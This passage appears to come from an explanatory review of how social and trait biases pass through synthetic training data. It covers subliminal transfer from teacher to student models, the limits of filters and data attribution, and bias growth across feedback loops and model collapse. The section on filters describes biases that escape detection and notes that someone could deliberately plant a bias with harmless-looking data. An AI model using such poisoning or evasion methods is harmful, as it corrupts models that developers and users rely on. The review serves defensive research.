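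All of these groups, including those who call the effect an artefact, reproduced its basic form in at least some models. There is good evidence that a student can acquire a teacher's trait from data that doesn't mention it, at least when the two models share a base and the student is trained with LoRA. This matters in practice because, as Nief and colleagues note, commercial fine-tuning services commonly use LoRA. How often the effect occurs by accident in a large assistant is much less certain. In these experiments, researchers deliberately gave the teacher a strong trait and usually trained the student on that teacher's output alone, whereas real instruction mixtures combine data from many sources.

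### What filters can and can't catch

A filter that checks examples one at a time can miss even visible bias, because an imbalance between groups shows only across the whole dataset. Developers can correct the imbalance once they find it, but to find it they have to know which groups and traits to count. Balancing the numbers may not be enough, since overrepresenting women among professors and software engineers didn't make Llama more accurate on women's biographies.

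In subliminal learning, the training text may show no sign of the bias it passes on. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) trained student models on paraphrases written by a teacher model with a preference for dolphins. This raised the students' own preference for dolphins by 19.1 percentage points when the original texts were on other subjects, and by 18.1 points when they contradicted the teacher's preference. The paper strictly checked that the paraphrases kept the original meaning, so a developer reading the contradictory ones would have found text that expressed the opposite of what the students learned.

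The number lists may still contain statistical traces. Tang and colleagues replaced every number in the training data with one drawn at random, so that the data preserved only how often each number came first in the teacher's lists. In Pythia, these artificial lists produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer. A developer who had both the teacher and its original version could look for such traces by comparing how often each writes particular numbers. But in OLMo the artificial lists produced only 5% to 36% of the transfer, and earlier research on chat models found that similar changes removed most of it.

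Another approach is to look for signs of the trait in how a model processes the data. Hadley and Gultepe found no sign of the teacher's favourite animal in the original model's activations. They also calculated how small changes to those activations would affect the model's loss on the data. The resulting directions correlated weakly with the animal's direction, but only when the teacher got its preference from an added direction. The researchers also already knew which direction to look for. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) tested methods that estimate how much each token influences the student. In some cases, students trained only on the tokens rated least influential picked up as much of the trait as students trained on a random selection. By contrast, *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports a method that identifies and prevents the transfer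 without harming the student's performance on its tasks.

Developers can reduce the risk by choosing a teacher with a different base model, as NVIDIA did for much of Nemotron 3 Ultra's instruction data. This helps less when the training data is ordinary prose than when it is numbers. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes earlier work in which a dataset of concise answers passed biases between model families, and none of the defences tested reliably detected them. The paper itself found that the words that reveal a bias vary with the model that wrote the data, so a list of suspicious words that works for one teacher may fail for another. *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows that someone could also deliberately plant a social bias using harmless-looking data.

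Filtered data can also make a student model worse in ways its developers weren't looking for. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), students trained on filtered synthetic data did worse on tests of toxicity, gender bias and truthfulness. Nearly all the students declined in a similar way, so fine-tuning itself may have caused part of the decline.

*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests recording which model wrote each part of the data and testing that model directly for unwanted traits. A bias is easier to find in a teacher's answers to direct questions than in its lists of numbers. Developers also need to test the student with the system prompts it will have in practice. A test without the usual system prompt would have missed most of the preferences that Nief and colleagues found.

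## Repeated training on model output

A student model's answers can become training data in turn when people post chatbot replies online and developers collect them to train the next model. The problem is older than chatbots. Taori and Hashimoto (2022) mention in *Data Feedback Loops* that Google researchers began to watermark their translation system's output because they feared training it on its own translations. A bias that grows slightly in each round of training could become large after many rounds, or it could level off.

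### Sampling or picking the likeliest label

Taori and Hashimoto studied a simple version of this loop. The first model trains on examples that people have labelled. In each later round, people label m new examples and the current model labels another k. Developers add both sets to the earlier data and train a new model on all of it.

Suppose the collection starts with 1,000 photos of women who work in health care. People have labelled 60% of them "nurse" and the rest "doctor", and nothing in the photos distinguishes the nurses from the doctors. A model that has learned this perfectly gives "nurse" a probability of 60% for every new photo. If it samples its labels from these probabilities, it labels about 300 of the next 500 photos "nurse", and the share of "nurse" labels in the collection stays at about 60%. If it always picks the likelier label, it labels all 500 "nurse", and the share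 rises to about 73% (1,100 of 1,500).

| Share labelled "nurse" (%) | Start | After 500 new photos | After 1,000 | After 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model samples | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Model gives the likelier label | 60 | 73.3 | 80 | 84 |
| Model gives the likelier label, people label half of the new photos | 60 | 66.7 | 70 | 72 |

Without new human labels, the share in the second row approaches 100%. In the third row it approaches 80%, because half of the added examples have human labels, 60% of which are "nurse", and half have model labels, all of which are "nurse". A developer who looks only at accuracy would choose the model that always answers "nurse", which makes the bias grow, because it is right 60% of the time, while the model that samples is right only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

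### How far a bias can drift

Taori and Hashimoto proved a limit on this growth. Let δ be the most by which a model's output can differ from its own training data on some measure of bias, such as the share of nurses. Then, however many rounds follow,

difference from the original human data ≤ (m + k) ÷ m × δ

The formula comes from a balance between the two kinds of new data. Suppose the collection has drifted by D and no longer changes. The new examples must then have an average drift of D as well. Human examples have none, and model-labelled ones have at most D + δ, so

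D = k ÷ (m + k) × (D + δ), which gives D = kδ ÷ m

The model trained on this collection can add another δ, for a total of (m + k)δ ÷ m. If δ is one percentage point and the model labels 80% of the new examples, its output can drift by at most five points. If it labels half, the limit is two points. Without any new human data, m is zero and there is no limit.

A model that samples from accurately learned probabilities has a small δ, so its bias stays limited. The model that always answers "nurse" starts 40 points above its data. If people supply half of the new labels, the formula allows a drift of 80 points, but this limit is uninformative because the share of "nurse" labels can rise by only 40 points.

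The proof assumes that δ doesn't grow with the dataset and that the kind of input never changes. Real users may break the second assumption. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop* that if a model keeps serving one group badly, that group will supply fewer queries for later training. In the 2023 published version of their paper, Taori and Hashimoto add that people choose which outputs to post, and that loops can run through several models.

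### Dogs, cooks and quotation marks

Taori and Hashimoto tested the theory in three settings. In the first, a model sorted small images into ten classes, and half of the images showed dogs. After 90 rounds, the share of images the model labelled as dogs had risen by 0.8 percentage points when it labelled 80% of the new images, and by 0.3 points when it labelled half. Its accuracy also improved because the dataset had grown tenfold.

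This stability is surprising because the classifier always gives its most likely label. Taori and Hashimoto explain it with earlier research on classifiers that fit their training data almost perfectly. If such a classifier has memorised the labels of many similar photos, some "nurse" and some "doctor", its label for a new photo depends on small details that make the photo resemble some of them more than others. Across many photos, it therefore gives the labels in roughly the same proportions as in the training data, much as if it had sampled them.

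The second test, on gender, required the model to name the activity in a photo and label the people in it. Taori and Hashimoto looked at activities, such as cooking, in which 60% to 80% of the human labels were female. Human labels for these activities averaged 70% female, but the first model's labels were already 90% female. After 16 rounds, the figure was 97% when the model labelled 80% of the new photos and 95% when it labelled half. Stereotypes also grew in activities where men were the majority, with the share of female labels falling below 10%.

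Most of the growth came from the first model, which added 20 points before the feedback loop started. The 16 rounds of feedback added five to seven more. More human labels made little difference, because the human-labeled photos had the right proportions but each new model exaggerated them again. The formula gave no useful limit here, since a δ of 20 points allows a drift of at least 40 points, and a starting share of 70% can rise by only 30.

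In the third test, GPT-2 completed sentences from a collection of web text, some of it toxic. In each round, Taori and Hashimoto fine-tuned the original GPT-2 again, and the model's own completions made up 80% of the new data. They compared two ways of generating completions. Nucleus sampling picks each token at random from the most likely ones, which together account for 90% of the probability. Beam search keeps several candidate continuations and returns the most likely one it finds.

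| Measure | Human text | First model | After 13 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic completions, nucleus sampling (%) | 23 | 14.5 | 14.5 |
| Toxic completions, beam search (%) | 23 | 14.5 | 11.5 |
| Quotation marks per completion, nucleus sampling | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Quotation marks per completion, beam search | 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.7 |

Toxicity stayed level with sampling and fell with beam search, although the paper's introduction mentions growing toxicity. Repetition, which the researchers measured by counting quotation marks, did grow, and with beam search it exceeded the limit from the formula. Beam search doesn't sample, and a fine-tuned language model doesn't usually fit its training data closely enough to behave like the image classifier.

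Taori and Hashimoto therefore fine-tuned GPT-2 for five times as long, so that it fitted its training data much more closely. With beam search, the final model wrote only 0.8 quotation marks per completion. However, its text was less coherent, and 25% of its five-token sequences came directly from the training data, up from 11%.

Chatbots usually write in a way that lies between sampling and picking the likeliest token. Developers set a temperature T, and the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results. At a temperature of 1 the model samples from its own probabilities, and near 0 it always picks the likeliest token. At 0.7, a 60% chance of "nurse" becomes 64%. That is a small change, but if each new model learns only from the previous one's output, it compounds to 92% after five rounds. At 0.9, the share reaches only 67%. (This assumes that a single token decides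 the label and that each model learns its data perfectly.)

### Five rounds of synthetic biographies

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tested whether social bias grows in such a loop before other signs of damage appear. They first trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a base model with half a billion parameters, on 27,752 human-written biographies from the Bias in Bios dataset, divided equally among 28 professions. They then had the trained model generate a new set of biographies at a temperature of 0.9, trained the same model on that set alone, and repeated the cycle five times.

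The model wrote the biographies in two ways. In the seeded version, it continued the first 30 tokens of each human biography, so it wrote about half of the text. In the few-shot version, it read three human biographies and wrote a complete new one.

To measure bias, Proskurina and colleagues had each model choose between two professions for human-written biographies it had not trained on. For each of 28 professions, they subtracted the model's accuracy on women's biographies from its accuracy on men's. The gap is the average size of these differences. CrowS-Pairs measures how often a model gives a stereotyped sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical one, so 50% is neutral. SOFA measures how much the probability of a stereotype varies with the group it mentions. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better.

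| Training text | Round | Perplexity | MMLU (%) | Professions correct (%) | Gap (points) | CrowS-Pairs (%) | SOFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | – | 44.4 | 83.4 | 10.3 | 55.6 | 0.43 |
| Human | 0 | 16.1 | 42.1 | 80.1 | 13.2 | 57.8 | 0.51 |
| Seeded | 1 | 13.6 | 42.0 | 80.8 | 15.8 | 61.3 | 0.65 |
| Seeded | 2 | 12.8 | 39.5 | 79.7 | 15.4 | 56.9 | 0.76 |
| Seeded | 3 | 12.1 | 35.5 | 80.5 | 15.9 | 57.2 | 0.83 |
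| Seeded | 4 | 11.5 | 33.8 | 81.9 | 20.4 | 59.1 | 0.90 |
| Seeded | 5 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 77.4 | 19.4 | 55.6 | 1.02 |
| Few-shot | 1 | 13.9 | 40.6 | 78.8 | 16.4 | 59.7 | 0.51 |
| Few-shot | 2 | 12.6 | 38.8 | 78.9 | 18.8 | 58.4 | 0.78 |
| Few-shot | 3 | 11.8 | 29.2 | 77.8 | 15.6 | 58.8 | 0.79 |
| Few-shot | 4 | 11.5 | 26.9 | 76.5 | 13.9 | 56.6 | 0.74 |
| Few-shot | 5 | 11.3 | 24.6 | 71.7 | 13.5 | 58.8 | 0.71 |

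Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows while perplexity still improves, which they call "fairness collapse". The seeded results after one round fit that description best, because the gap and both other bias scores had risen while MMLU and accuracy on professions had hardly changed.

The results from later rounds are less clear. With few-shot biographies, the gap rose for two rounds and then fell almost to its starting level. By then the model scored no better on MMLU than random guessing, so its choices may have become too poor to show a consistent bias. CrowS-Pairs scores had no steady trend in either version. The falling perplexity is also weaker evidence than it seems that the model still worked well, because the researchers measured it on each round's own training text, and a model's text is usually easier to predict than a person's.

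The most useful comparison is with a model trained repeatedly on the human biographies. After five training runs, its MMLU score had fallen to 34.6% and its gap was 12.6 points. After the same number of runs (round 4), the seeded model had almost the same MMLU score, 33.8%, but a gap of 20.4 points. So the loss of general knowledge came mainly from repeated training on a small set of biographies, and the larger gap came from the synthetic text.

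Proskurina and colleagues also tried a milder loop, in which they trained a fresh copy of the same starting model on each round's new text. In the seeded version, the gap rose to 17.5 points after one round and 17.9 after five. In the few-shot version, it rose to 16.4 after one round and 18.9 after five. Much of the increase therefore came from the first round of synthetic text, as in the gender test by Taori and Hashimoto.

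The results for individual professions show both gender stereotyping and noise. In the seeded loop, the model's recognition rate was 9 points higher for female nurses than for male nurses at the start, and 43 points higher after five rounds. Among attorneys, men's lead grew from 21 to 49 points. But among fashion models, women led by 21 points in round 4 and men led by 24 points in round 5. The study gives no margins of error, so a change of a few points from one round to the next may be chance.

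All of these results come from continued pre-training of one very small model on biographies. The model learned to predict plain text, not to follow instructions, so the results are only indirect evidence about instruction tuning. A large assistant trained on a broad mix of data from several teacher models may behave quite differently.

### Drift towards the model's own level

Feeding a model's output back into it doesn't necessarily increase bias. In *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data*, Kattamuri, Vats and colleagues (2025) had the chat version of Gemma 2 2B extend lists of 50 instructions, such as a request to describe a nurse's responsibilities. The starting lists had little, moderate or strong gender bias. In each of three rounds, the model wrote five new instructions from every instruction in the previous round. The researchers then measured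 the share of instructions whose vectors were clearly closer to typical men's jobs than to typical women's jobs, or the reverse. They also measured the share of gendered instructions that paired a pronoun with a stereotypical job.

| Bias of the first list | By vectors (%) | By pronouns (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 8.0 → 10.9 | 20.0 → 34.2 |
| Moderate | 18.0 → 13.4 | 46.7 → 57.9 |
| Strong | 27.3 → 20.3 | 54.2 → 53.5 |

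By the first measure, a low bias rose and a high one fell, so Kattamuri and colleagues concluded that the text drifts towards the model's own level of 11% to 13%. The strongly biased list had not yet reached that level after three rounds and was still at 20%. The pronoun measure mostly rose, but it could also be moving towards a single level, of about 55%.

The researchers never retrained Gemma, so its own level of bias could not change. In a full loop, each new model trains on the drifted text, so that level can change too. The experiment still explains why the same loop can strengthen a bias in a dataset that starts below the model's level and weaken it in one that starts above.

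### Keeping the real data

Repeated training can also ruin the text as a whole, which researchers call model collapse. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) describe how models trained on earlier models' output move further from the original data, and rare cases gradually disappear. Suppose one biography in 1,000 is of a male midwife, and a model that has learned this rate perfectly writes 1,000 new biographies. There is a 37% chance that none of them is of a male midwife. If that happens and the next model trains only on these biographies, it can't learn that male midwives exist. Sampling keeps each group's share the same on average, but a small group can still disappear by chance, and it doesn't return in later models trained only on that output.

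Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) proposed adding each model's output to the earlier data, including the original human text, instead of replacing it. An example such as a male midwife then stays in the data whatever later models write. Proskurina and colleagues note that research on such mixtures shows enough human data can prevent or weaken collapse. But human data doesn't always stop bias from growing. Taori and Hashimoto kept all their data and added new human labels in every round, and the share of female labels still rose to 95%.

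In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested how repeated training on model output affects political bias. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on 1,518 American news articles, a third each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The model then wrote a synthetic version of every article, always picking the most likely token, and the next model was trained on these versions. The researchers used a classifier to label the political lean of the output. After training on the balanced human articles, 53.7% of GPT-2's articles leaned right. The share peaked at 67.6% in the sixth generation.

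The share in the tenth generation was 41.9% when the researchers put a random 10% of the human articles back into the data each time, and 42.7% when they kept all earlier data. Both figures were above the one-third share in the human articles but below the share in the first fine-tuned model. Both remedies also kept the text readable. Longer training, Taori and Hashimoto's remedy, helped only in early generations and made the text worse.

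Wang and colleagues nevertheless argue that bias can grow even when the remedy prevents collapse. In a second experiment, they started with only centrist articles and again put 10% of them back each time. The share of centrist output rose from 72.9% to 88.2%. But the human articles were all centrist, and putting them back pulled the model's output towards them, as one would expect. This isn't amplification relative to the training data, because the output never became more centrist than the data.

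They also looked inside the model for separate causes of the changes in political bias and text quality. Of 9,216 neurons (single units in GPT-2's feed-forward layers), 3,243 had weights that changed in step with political bias, and 1,033 had weights that changed in step with text quality. The two groups shared 389 neurons, close to the 364 expected if the groups were unrelated. This fits the idea of separate causes, but these are correlations, and a 5% significance threshold would put about 460 neurons in each group by chance alone.

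The political scores may also be unreliable for later generations. The classifier was trained on real journalism, but without a remedy, the text it scored was largely incoherent by the tenth generation.

Human text can therefore keep a model's output from drifting over repeated training, but only at the balance of sides found in the human text. If that balance is skewed, developers could put back more human articles from the under-represented side. Wang and colleagues warn that this selection makes the sample less like the original data, which could bring back some of the collapse that the human articles were meant to prevent.
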